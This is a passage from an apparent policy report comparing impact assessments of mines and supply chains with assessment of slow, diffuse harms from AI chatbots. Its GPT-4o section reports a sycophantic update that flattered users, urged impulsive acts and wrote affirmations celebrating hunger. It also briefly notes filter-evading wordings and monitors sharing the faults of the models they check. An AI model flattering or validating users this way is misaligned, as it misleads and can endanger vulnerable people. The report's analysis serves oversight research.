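The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring an assessment of slow harm to users. Every year, the largest platforms and search engines must look for systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of their services. They must consider illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health, the protection of children and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Independent auditors check whether the companies have met their duties, and the companies later publish their assessments, which may omit confidential information.

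Because the assessment is yearly, a platform can compare its users over time, which a developer can't do before a model has any users. Lawmakers expected these duties to reach some AI products. The European Union's 2026 amendments give the Commission powers to supervise AI systems that qualify as very large platforms or search engines, or are built into one. Google Search, which shows AI-written summaries above many of its results, is already on the Commission's list of very large search engines.

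Each company still assesses only its own service. If a teenager talks to an AI character on one platform, asks another company's chatbot for advice and sees AI-written posts on a third, no company has to estimate the combined effect.

### Voluntary methods and the US framework

In November 2024, the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors study an AI system's context, consult the people it may affect, rate the possible harms and plan how to reduce them. They rate each harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, which resembles the UN's approach to human rights due diligence. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, guides organisations in assessing the effects of an AI system on individuals, groups and society. Both methods are broad enough to include any of the five harms, but neither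 requires anyone to look for them, and both work best when assessors know what the system is for.

The American framework is harder to judge. A June 2026 executive order called for developers to give the federal government voluntary access to leading models before release. The order doesn't require licenses, though Lawfare, a legal publication, argued in October that the government's use of export controls had created a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether officials consider slow harms to users at all.

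### What developers publish with a new model

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card or model card, which describes the model and its test results. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 such reports by developers and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant the report contained nothing on the topic, and 3 meant readers could properly understand the test.

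Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the team found its sources. They searched for outside evaluations topic by topic, so a paper on bias entered the sample because it tested for bias, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it skipped. The comparison is still useful for showing where developers publish least.

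| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Privacy | Average of all seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Reporting on environmental costs has declined sharply, from an average score of 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Developers evidently knew how to report these costs, because several had done so. The decline in reporting on bias is less certain. The average fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, but it rose to 1.09 in the following quarter, and a few models can change a quarterly average substantially.

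Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies stay silent about the environment because they don't want to look bad. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but they fit the pattern in the scores. Developers covered sensitive content, which can embarrass a company within hours, more consistently than any other topic.

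Reuel and colleagues left out effects on people and society, such as inequality, trust, jobs and the concentration of power, because these depend on how people use a model. This was reasonable, since a developer can measure a model's electricity use before release but not its effect on employment. But it means that even the largest count of social impact reporting excludes most of the harms this report considers. The study also scored how much detail a report gave, not how good the test was.

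Some companies have begun to test for behaviour that could harm users gradually. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models, and published results the following month in the system card for GPT-5.1. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 covers sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. These tests are an improvement because they address a probable cause of the harm.

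Current assessments grade a model's replies, not its effects on the people who use it. A tester can check whether a chatbot encourages a user to drop their friends, but a chatbot that never does so could still take up the evenings the user used to spend with them. Zhao and colleagues found a difference in loneliness only by taking AI away from several hundred people for two weeks. A developer could run a similar trial with a new model before release, but would have to delay the release or accept a very short trial.

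### A human rights assessment of the whole industry

BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) has a wider scope than any system card. It assesses generative AI in general rather than one product, and covers suppliers of training data, model developers, companies that build products on those models, deployers and individual users. BSR's consultants followed the UN's method and drew on interviews with people in the industry, researchers and civil society organisations, as well as confidential assessments that BSR had carried out for companies over the previous two years.

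BSR grouped the risks under equality, access to information, privacy, economic and social rights, bodily integrity, and freedom of thought. Several diffuse harms fit these headings, and BSR gives significant job losses in the creative industry as an example of the risks. An assessment of a whole industry can name such harms more easily than one company's assessment can, because no company has to admit to causing them. But BSR describes its risk analysis as high-level, so it cannot establish how many people a particular chatbot harms.

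BSR has an interest in the subject, since it sells human rights assessments and its members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. BSR also points out that companies have published few human rights assessments of AI in full, which limits what everyone else can know. Mining companies also rarely published theirs in full.

BSR concludes that comprehensive risk mitigation by the developers of general-purpose models "may not be possible or appropriate", because at that stage nobody knows what the models will be used for. The companies closest to a particular use are often better placed to spot its risks, but many are small, and BSR acknowledges that they may lack the money and technical skill. It recommends that the companies developing and deploying the models share information, and that one of them act as a single point of contact for people who have suffered harm, so that the companies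 can't blame each other.

### What a deployer would have to estimate

Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, show how risks might be estimated once a model's use is known. For a specific task, they test how often a model's output could damage a particular right, how badly, and whether some groups suffer more than others. They tried this on political journalism by asking five models to write about Donald Trump's false claim in a 2024 debate that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. A model did badly if it repeated the claim without correcting it, left out an important public event or denied the claim without giving evidence.

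Their method handles one feature of diffuse harm well. It combines the rate of bad outputs with how often people perform the task, so a rare error in a very common task can count as a serious risk. In the earlier chatbot example, rare dangerous advice adds up to 1,000 cases a week. A developer can estimate the error rate before release with enough tests, but it can only guess at the number of conversations. A clinic that uses the model knows how many conversations its own patients have, but not how many take place elsewhere.

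Raman and colleagues do not measure whether a harm can be repaired, because that depends on who is using the model. For example, a newspaper may have an editor who catches the mistake, but a person writing a blog post probably doesn't. The researchers measure what a model writes, so they would need other evidence to find out whether readers believed it, or how reading many such articles affects public opinion over several years.

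Developers and deployers can each leave the harder work of assessing effects on people to the other. A developer can say that these effects depend on the deployer. A deployer with duties under Article 27 may, in similar cases, rely on an assessment the provider has already carried out. Many deployers will have no such duty. A private tutoring service, for instance, could compare its pupils' unaided test results at the beginning and end of a school year, which no developer could do before releasing a model. But if its chatbot only explains homework, it probably doesn't count as high-risk under the AI Act, in which case Article 27 wouldn't require the comparison.

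## Do the findings from mines and supply chains carry over to AI?

Assessments of mines and suppliers missed diffuse, cumulative or delayed harms for six main reasons. Assessors gave credit for mitigation measures that had not been tested, studied one project at a time, worked for the company they were assessing, lacked a baseline, did not ask the people affected, and stopped looking too soon. AI companies can avoid some of these mistakes, because a developer can run a model a million times before release and change it afterwards. But others are harder to avoid with AI, because nobody knows in advance who will use a model or for what.

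### Untested mitigation

None of the companies at the 25 American mines had tested the mitigation their forecasts relied on. An AI developer has less excuse for not testing, because it can send the same 100,000 requests to a model with and without a new safety filter and compare the answers.

Such a test covers only the requests that the testers think of. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Theresa List predicted in *Understanding and Regulating ChatGPT, and Other Large Generative AI Models* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that its filters would always have gaps. Users had already found wordings that made it write hateful posts. Unlike seepage through a liner, people who want a forbidden answer keep searching for weak points.

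Mitigation for slow harms is closer to the mining case. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to suggest that lonely users call a friend. The company can easily check that the chatbot makes the suggestion, but it would need a long trial with real people to find out whether anyone calls and whether they are less lonely six months later. If it lowers its risk estimate without that trial, it is repeating what the mines' assessors did with their liners.

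### One project at a time

This problem carries over to AI almost unchanged. The twelve companion apps in the earlier example are each too small to need an assessment, like the twelve projects in the herding district.

A mine and a wind farm remain separate sites even when their effects combine, but the parts of an AI system are harder to separate. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that once a company has trained a general-purpose model further on its own data or built it into a product, nobody can cleanly divide the result into its original components. They expect this to make lawsuits over responsibility longer and more expensive.

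Total harm could be easier to add up for AI, though. The Swedish authorities would have needed records from mining, forestry and energy companies, while a few AI providers supply the models behind a large share of chatbots. A regulator could ask each provider how many conversations show signs of emotional dependence. The total would leave out models that people download and run themselves, and it would count a person who uses three services three times. Still, it would be better than any total available for the reindeer pasture. As in Sweden, no one has the authority to ask for it.

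### Company control

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, argues that assessors depend on expertise and information that only a system's creators have. Technology companies will therefore always have some discretion, and regulators will need their cooperation. People near a mine can at least sample the river, and one Sami community mapped its own pasture, but outsiders can't see what people ask a chatbot or how often they ask.

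Outsiders can test the product itself, and this has worked. The Gender Shades project, led by Joy Buolamwini, found that commercial facial recognition systems were least accurate on the faces of darker-skinned women. A year later, the systems it had tested were significantly less biased than systems it had not tested. That bias was visible in the systems' output, but an outsider who sends questions to a chatbot learns nothing about what happens to its other users.

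In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) compare environmental, human rights and algorithmic assessments by who judges the result. A government agency judges a mine's environmental assessment, but a company that commissions a human rights assessment usually judges its own. They warn that such companies may come to define for themselves what counts as a harm.

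In 2018, Facebook commissioned BSR to assess its role in the conflict in Myanmar. Metcalf and colleagues object that BSR described risks to rights in the abstract and did not mention the 650,000 Rohingya refugees who had fled to Bangladesh. Gaumond and Régis (2023), in *Assessing Impacts of AI on Human Rights*, add that BSR did not examine the algorithm that ranked posts in users' news feeds. The assessment came after the violence, but it still had some effect. Facebook published it, which is unusual, and partly in response removed accounts linked to the Myanmar military, including its commander-in-chief's.

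### No baseline

To measure a project's impact, assessors have to compare the world with what it would have been without the project. Metcalf and colleagues call this "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor". An AI company, unlike a mining company, can make the comparison with a real experiment, by giving a new model to a random selection of users and keeping the rest on the old one.

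However, the comparison is usually with the previous model, which may already have done harm. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). If each of five updates made users 2% more dependent, which is too little for a short trial to detect, all five would pass and dependence would end up about 10% higher. The same problem arose with the winter pasture in Sweden, where assessors treated all earlier losses as normal.

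Comparing life before and after chatbots is already difficult. Cheating on schoolwork with general-purpose AI went from negligible to widespread within a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A school that hadn't recorded how well its pupils wrote without help before then can't do so now. The comparison is easier for economists and researchers who study scientific writing, because payroll records and old abstracts already existed.

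### People who are not asked

Asking the people affected can reveal harms that assessors miss in mines and supply chains, but this method transfers badly to AI. Swedish herders knew about harms that the consultants had left out, and Bangladeshi garment workers reported far more harassment than auditors did. However, the Turkish students who had learned less from their chatbot did not realise it, and users of Claude gave better ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering them. Asking these students and users would produce sincere but misleading answers.

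There is also no list of people to ask, since a model's neighbours include its users' children, classmates and colleagues, in any country.

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) recommends involving a wide range of people, such as community advocates and labour organisers. For slow harms, the most useful participants would be people who see many cases. A teacher who marks 120 unaided essays a year might notice a decline that no pupil could, and a crisis counsellor might hear the same chatbot's advice from several callers. Like the herders, who had watched the same land for decades, they might see patterns that a user filling in a satisfaction survey would miss.

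### Studies that end too soon

Mining assessors often did not assess impacts after a mine closed. AI developers usually have only weeks for testing, and a longer study may be out of date before it ends. If researchers take two years to show that a model harms users, the company will probably have replaced the model and can reply that the finding concerns an old product.

The users stay the same from one model to the next, however. Someone who stops writing their own letters when using one model probably won't start again with the next, so assessors could follow people for several years and record which models they used. They could not easily tell which model caused a harm, but they wouldn't need to, just as a health authority can study lung disease in smokers without knowing which cigarettes caused it.

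The effects may also spread into other parts of people's lives. Lane (2023), in *Preventing long-term risks to human rights in smart cities*, gives the example of a city whose AI discriminates against some children in their education, which could later affect their jobs and standard of living. Lane wants companies to continue due diligence over time because they cannot fully predict how the technology will develop, how a system will behave or what customers will use it for. Assessors of a mine can count forward from the closure date in its plan, but chatbots have no set closure date.

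### How many people would a trial need?

Suppose a harm affects one user in 10,000 each week. For a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users, the total OpenAI reported in September 2026, that means 120,000 cases a week. A week-long trial with 1,000 people before release would have only about a 10% chance of showing even one case, because the chance that all 1,000 escape harm is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%.

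| People in a one-week trial | Cases to expect | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10 | More than 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, the number of people needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case is about three divided by the rate of harm, which here is 30,000. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the volunteers are as vulnerable as ordinary users, though a careful company would probably exclude children and people in crisis. It also assumes that someone recognises a case when it happens.

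A crisis in a chatbot user doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. Suppose such a crisis happens to one person in 10,000 each week without the chatbot, and the chatbot doubles the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the company would need to follow about 235,000 people with the chatbot and as many without it for a week. Zhao and colleagues had 625 people in their trial of giving up AI, which was enough to study average loneliness but not rare crises.

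These numbers matter much less if the harm is a bad answer, because testers can simulate 30,000 conversations with a model in a short time and use another model to check the replies. Harms that happen in a person's life, such as loneliness, are harder to test for because simulated users don't experience them.

A company with a billion users can also reach these numbers by releasing a model in stages. If it gives a new version to 1% of 1.2 billion users, 12 million people have it, and at the assumed rate about 1,200 of them would come to harm in the first week. A mining company can't open 1% of a mine to see what happens. But the staged release still harms those 1,200 people, and the company learns from them only if it is looking for the right kind of harm.

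### Watching a model and withdrawing it

Providers also have better monitoring than mines. The owner of Twin Creeks learned of its leak when cyanide reached a monitoring well, whereas a provider's own servers process users' conversations. This access made the large study of Claude's conversations possible, though the study covers what users type, not whether they later quit their jobs. A provider sees much less when another company runs the model, and nothing when people run a downloaded copy on their own computers.

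Waste rock keeps producing acid after a mine closes, but a provider can change or withdraw a model on its own servers within days. The provider can't recall copies that people have downloaded, or undo what users have done on a chatbot's advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is a good test of the comparison because the company published a frank account of its mistakes. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out the update, which was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

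OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff had talked to the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests concentrated on malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version.

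None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for how models should behave discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these "subjective flags" against the positive figures, released the update, and later called that the wrong decision. Boliden had also called the herders' analysis of the Laver mine "subjective" when it dismissed it.

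OpenAI thinks several changes together tipped the model towards flattery, though each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal (a score that steers a model during training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI pulled a GPT-4o update after users quickly complained that the model had become excessively agreeable. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated hunger. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted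 about five days, whereas at Panguna the first comprehensive results came out 35 years after mining stopped.

| Cause of failure | Did it occur in the GPT-4o update? |
|---|---|
| Untested mitigation | Yes. No release test checked whether the main reward signal still prevented flattery. |
| One project at a time | Partly. OpenAI tested the combined model as well as each change, but not for this fault. |
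| Company control | Yes. OpenAI chose the checks and made the decision itself. |
| No baseline | No. The trial compared the new version with the old one. |
| People not asked | Partly. Trial users gave ratings, but OpenAI overruled its uneasy testers. |
| Study too short | Yes. OpenAI relied too much on short-term feedback. |

The last row comes from OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), in which the company conceded that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

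The speed of the withdrawal is encouraging, but this harm was unusually easy to see. Anyone could spot the flattery in a single reply, without a baseline or a control group. A slightly more agreeable version would probably have drawn few complaints and stayed in service for months. OpenAI's account also contains no estimate of how many people acted on the model's encouragement during those five days. The episode is therefore weak evidence that providers would quickly correct faults that are harder to notice.

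After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative.

### The Collingridge dilemma

OpenAI also said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in 1980. While people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Companies and customers have adapted to the technology by then, and many have a reason to defend it. Writers on AI safety use the term "evidence dilemma" for a similar problem, in which AI advances so fast that governments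 must decide before the evidence about a risk is complete.

The GPT-4o update only partly fits Collingridge's dilemma. OpenAI learned about the harm late, but could easily correct it by restoring an older model. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge distinguished correcting a particular error from steering a whole technology, and OpenAI only had to correct an error. If researchers found in 2030 that chatbots had weakened a generation's writing, restoring an older model would not help, because the older model writes essays too. By then, schools would have changed their homework, and employers would expect staff to use the tools.

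Collingridge did not expect forecasting to improve much, so he wanted societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and easy to correct, to keep alternatives available, and to continue monitoring technologies after they become established. Frequent model updates fit this advice, but reliance on a few providers does not. A school that kept some handwritten exams would follow it in a small way, because it could still measure unaided skill and would have an alternative to fall back on.

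Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge did not say how to decide who counts as affected before a technology spreads, or how those people could gain real influence over companies and governments. Both problems are worse for a model with a billion users than for a mine.

### Is it futile to assess general-purpose AI in advance?

Some critics go further and argue that nobody can usefully assess a general-purpose model before release. Hacker, Engel and List made this argument against a draft of the EU AI Act, which would have required developers to manage the risks of every possible use of their models. They wrote that this "borders on the impossible", and that the task gets harder as models improve, because better models have more uses. They compared it to requiring every screw to be fit for a combat aircraft, when only the screws used in aircraft need to meet that standard.

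Wang and colleagues explain that assessors of an AI system that scores loan applications know what a right answer is, what kinds of application it will receive, and that others can repeat their test. Assessors of a general-purpose model have none of these advantages. The model's behaviour also changes with the instructions and extra training that deployers add. Assessors who study the model alone leave out the people and institutions around it, a mistake Wang and colleagues call the "framing trap". Their example of the trap is a vetoed California bill that would have made developers assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable critical harm.

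Both groups want to keep assessment. Hacker, Engel and List propose releasing powerful models in stages and putting the full duties on whoever uses one for a high-risk purpose. Wang and colleagues also prefer to regulate uses and consequences. They accept rules triggered by a model's technical properties only when other regulation is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms.

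That exception suits a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but not one that slightly increases loneliness. That harm is mild in each person and hard to attribute, so deployers would be responsible for assessing it. Each would study only its own users, and no assessment would capture the total, as happened in the herding district. For diffuse harms, moving the assessment closer to the use solves the framing problem but brings back the cumulative one.

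Experience with other technologies partly answers the pessimists. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that the most extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma would imply "complete futility", and that history refutes this. Industrial countries have cut many kinds of pollution and made flying extremely safe. But those risks were easier to control. Pollution consists of materials that scientists already understand, and even a disruptive invention "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Aviation risks are concentrated in a fairly small number of organisations that can build in several layers of protection. The article lists AI among the hardest cases because the technology is loosely defined and its risks depend on what people do with it.

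Much of that success also came from fixing problems after they appeared. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cut their emissions later. The article lists environmental impact assessment among the tools that were meant to inform decisions in advance but rarely did, and that often became a matter of procedure. So history is good evidence that societies can control technological risks, but much weaker evidence that they can foresee them.

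Scholars of algorithmic impact assessment, which covers automated decision systems, defend it on other grounds. Data & Society answers the objection that algorithms are too complex to regulate by arguing that an assessment can assign responsibility for harms without lawmakers having to write the science into law. It also points out that a system can do harm while working as intended. For example, accurate facial recognition may deter people from joining a protest. Similarly, a chatbot that writes a flawless essay for a pupil may harm the pupil's learning.

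Metcalf and colleagues add that assessors measure stand-ins for harm, such as a pollutant in a stream, rather than the illness it causes. They want measures as close as possible to the harm itself, and an outside body with the power to demand changes. Both conditions are sensible, and the mining record supports them. But even with both in place, the best consultation would rarely reveal a harm to one user in 10,000. Data & Society acknowledges that it is still uncertain how well algorithmic assessments address harms in practice.

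Many of the failures described so far involved harms that assessors or developers already knew about but had not soundly estimated or tested for. Mining assessors usually named water pollution, and OpenAI had discussed sycophancy. The futility argument is strongest against listing every use of a model, but a developer could choose measures for the slow harms of chatbots without doing so, because researchers have already named them, including emotional dependence and loss of skill.

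An advance estimate can be useful even if it is wrong. Kuipers and colleagues could show how badly the mines' forecasts had failed only because the law had required them in writing. If an AI developer published the rate of emotional dependence it expected after six months, and how it would measure that rate, outsiders could check the estimate in the same way. Without a published estimate, the developer can say afterwards that the result was about what it expected.

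## What catches these harms when an advance assessment does not?

Outsiders can check a published forecast only if someone has collected the data to compare it with, and the check protects people only if someone acts on the result. Regulators, unions and communities have tried several ways to do both for mines and factories. Each has a rough counterpart in AI, usually newer and weaker.

### Follow-up of mines and monitoring of models

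Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues report in *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up* that companies and regulators are often criticised for neglecting follow-up after a project is approved. Academics have audited forecasts since the 1980s, but they do it for research and can't make a company change anything.

Canada's federal law requires follow-up, which compares monitoring results with the assessors' predictions, while provinces have their own rules. MacKay, James and colleagues (2024), in *Follow-up programs*, searched the approval conditions of 45 projects in British Columbia and the Arctic territory of Nunavut. Every project had a condition about monitoring, but only 60% had one that mentioned follow-up, and the share fell to 30% among the 23 projects approved under British Columbia's law alone. Without follow-up, a company can monitor a stream for years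 and nobody may check whether it contains more copper than predicted. The keyword count is a crude measure, since a condition may require this comparison without using the word "follow-up", and the paper is a draft by consultants who work on such projects. MacKay, James and colleagues also report that inspectors concentrate on the construction period and that companies need not always publish their monitoring results, which makes delayed harms especially easy to miss.

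In British Columbia's Elk Valley, regulators measured a cumulative harm well but still let it grow. Coal mining there releases selenium, which builds up through the food chain and can harm fish and birds. *An Audit of Compliance and Enforcement of the Mining Sector* (2016), by the Auditor General of British Columbia, found that the province's environment ministry tracked selenium for 20 years and saw dramatic annual increases, but "took no substantive action". No rule required the ministry to step in when selenium reached a set level.

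*Why small gains on Elk Valley water pollution don’t mean the problem* (2026), an article by Wildsight, a local conservation group that campaigns on the issue, reports that the mines now have four treatment plants and that selenium has stopped rising. Mining companies say the plants remove 95 to 99% of the selenium from the water they treat. But in 2024–25 the plants removed only 46% of the selenium that the mines produced, because the rest never reached a plant. An AI company could make the same mistake if it reported how well its website's safety filter works but left out the customers who use the model without that filter.

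Some northern Canadian regulators use action levels to try to prevent a repeat of the Elk Valley. The Mackenzie Valley Land and Water Board's *Guidelines for Adaptive Management* define an action level as an amount of measured change that triggers a response. At the Mary River iron mine in Nunavut, the review board expects triggers that force a response "long before adverse impacts are likely", according to the plan of the mine's owner, Baffinland. Even if an advance assessment forecasts poorly, assessors can use it to choose what to measure, record its level before work starts and decide how much change is too much.

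*The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*, a review of ten assessments from British Columbia, found that assessors used numerical thresholds for fewer than 10% of the things they were meant to protect. When an effect did exceed a threshold, the assessors found other grounds for calling it insignificant. A permit therefore needs to state the level that triggers action and what that action is, so that nobody can argue the result away later.

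The EU's Code of Practice expects providers of the most capable AI models to keep monitoring them after release. Users' conversations are the richest source of information for this, but they are also extremely private. In 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio, designed to study conversations while protecting privacy. An AI model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as its topic, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar conversations, and the model writes a short description of each group. The system discards groups with too few people, since a very small group could identify someone. Analysts see the descriptions and counts but not the messages.

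The privacy rule can hide a rare harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts sample a million conversations and the system drops any group smaller than 1,000. A problem that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would produce a group of 100, which the system would drop. Analysts can avoid this by telling the model in advance which problem to count, as Sharma and colleagues did when they searched Claude's conversations for signs of disempowerment. An advance assessment that names emotional dependence as a possible harm is useful if only because it gives analysts a specific problem to count.

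Analyzing conversations can't show what people do after they close the chat, what they ask a rival's chatbot, or which jobs employers never advertised. The AI model that classifies the conversations may also share the faults of the model it is checking. For example, a chatbot that agrees too readily might fail to flag the same fault in another.

Outsiders can't run the analysis, so they depend on the company to do it and publish the results. A wave of complaints prompted OpenAI to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days. A slow rise in emotional dependence would be less obvious, with each month's figure only slightly worse than the last. Before release, a provider could commit to pausing a model if, say, the share of users showing signs of emotional dependence rose by a quarter. The Code does not require such a commitment for emotional dependence.

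### The Bangladesh accord and outside access to AI

After the Rana Plaza factory collapsed in 2013, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Social auditors had usually worked for one buyer or for the factory itself, but the Accord's engineers worked for all the brands and unions together and published their findings. Brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. The unions could also take a brand to arbitration, and in 2018 one brand paid $2.3 million to settle such a case.

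The brands paid for the inspections in proportion to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each under the original agreement. Factory owners paid for most of the repairs, although the brands had promised to make sure the owners could afford them. A local body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in 2020. By 30 September 2026, the agreement covered 248 brands, 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers, according to the International Accord, and inspectors had made 76,804 visits.

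The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) lists 156,325 safety hazards at 1,773 factories up to the end of June. Inspectors had confirmed that factories had corrected 81% of them. Inspectors found 60,413 of the hazards, or 39%, during follow-up visits. Some of these will have been new, such as a blocked staircase, and the first inspectors probably missed others. A single assessment before the first order would not have caught either kind.

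Progress on boilers has been much slower. Inspectors had confirmed repairs for only 13% of the 23,871 hazards they found. Factories said that far more were ready to check, and regular follow-up visits had begun only a year earlier. But the inspectors could stop the most dangerous machines. Of 641 boilers with critical defects, factories had repaired 51%, temporarily shut down 36% and permanently shut down 13%, so none was still running with those defects.

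Researchers have found wider benefits, but they can't credit all of them to the Accord because the government, the brands and other safety programmes were making changes over the same years. Bossavie, Cho and Heath, in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, used national labour surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with workers in other industries before and after Rana Plaza. Working conditions in garment factories improved, but women's wage gains did not last.

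The Accord was designed for rare, sudden harms, and its inspectors look at exits, wiring and columns. It solved the problem of many buyers for those hazards, since 248 brands rely on one inspection and none can blame the others. It did much less about overtime, which the same brands cause together through their prices and deadlines. In November 2025 the Accord expanded its complaints channel so that workers can report abuses beyond health and safety (International Accord, *Expansion of the Worker Complaints Mechanism in Bangladesh*, 2025). But a complaint does not measure how the buyers' combined prices affect working hours.

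The nearest AI equivalent is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. These companies choose and pay their own auditors, which is a weakness because factory auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. Under the Code of Practice, providers of the most capable models are also expected to bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions, but these evaluators test the model, not its effects on users over time.

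Since October 2025, the Act has also let researchers studying systemic risks in the EU apply to a national regulator for a large platform's internal data. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The data could answer questions that a company would rather not investigate, such as whether teenagers who talk most to an AI character sleep less the following month.

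Researchers' right to data has been hard to enforce even for public posts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The right also covers only services above the Digital Services Act's size threshold, so a company whose chatbot falls outside that group can withhold its records. The AI Act gives researchers no similar right.

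Organisations that buy AI could copy the accord. Hospitals that use the same model could jointly pay one inspector, publish the results and agree to leave a provider that refuses to fix a serious fault. Together they might have leverage that each lacks alone. They would first need to agree on what the inspector should look for, which would be harder for a harm such as doctors losing skills than it was for unsafe buildings in Bangladesh, where engineers already had building codes.

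### Kiruna and the assessment of whole populations

The state-owned company LKAB has mined iron ore in Kiruna, in northern Sweden, since the end of the nineteenth century. In 2012 it began negotiating with two Sami herding communities there, Laevas and Gabna, and after more than a year they signed a cooperation agreement to assess the cumulative effect of all mining impacts on the herds. *Indigenous-led participatory and cumulative impact assessment on indigenous cultural landscapes* (Blom, 2023) describes the work from the side of the communities, which Blom represented on the steering group. LKAB paid for a joint working group, which in 2015 finished a manual that has guided assessments in Kiruna since. Protect Sápmi, a Sami foundation in Norway, then developed the method through more than ten large studies for herding districts there.

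The method has outlasted the partnership, which ended when Gabna cancelled the agreement on 1 December 2025. Gabna's statement, which appears in Cultural Survival's *Indigenous Reindeer Herders in Sweden End Cooperation Agreement with LKAB*, said LKAB had paid no compensation for any of the grazing land it had destroyed, and that confidentiality clauses kept the community from revealing how the company handled their disagreements. Gabna also objected to LKAB's plan for another mine, Per Geijer, which it says would cut its land in two and end traditional herding.

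LKAB had described the relationship differently in an earlier statement, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *LKAB responded*. It said that it had a close dialogue with Gabna, that it wanted to minimise the effect on herding, and that Sami villages had analysed the impact of previous projects with its support. Both accounts may be accurate, because a company can pay for a thorough study and still make the decision itself. The herders could use the manual to count their losses, but it gave them no power to refuse further ones.

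Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) later worked with Gabna on a human rights assessment of Per Geijer. According to SEI's *New method can reduce risk of violating Sámi rights* (2026), they identified six conditions that a community needs to keep its rights to land and culture, and judged that the mine would seriously harm nearly all of them. LKAB declined to contribute information or check the facts. When the results came out in April 2026, nobody had done a human rights impact assessment for LKAB's own application, submitted in June 2024. Johnson's *LKAB plan for Swedish rare earths mine could breach Sami rights* reports that even with a mining concession, LKAB would need an environmental permit, and that either decision could be appealed.

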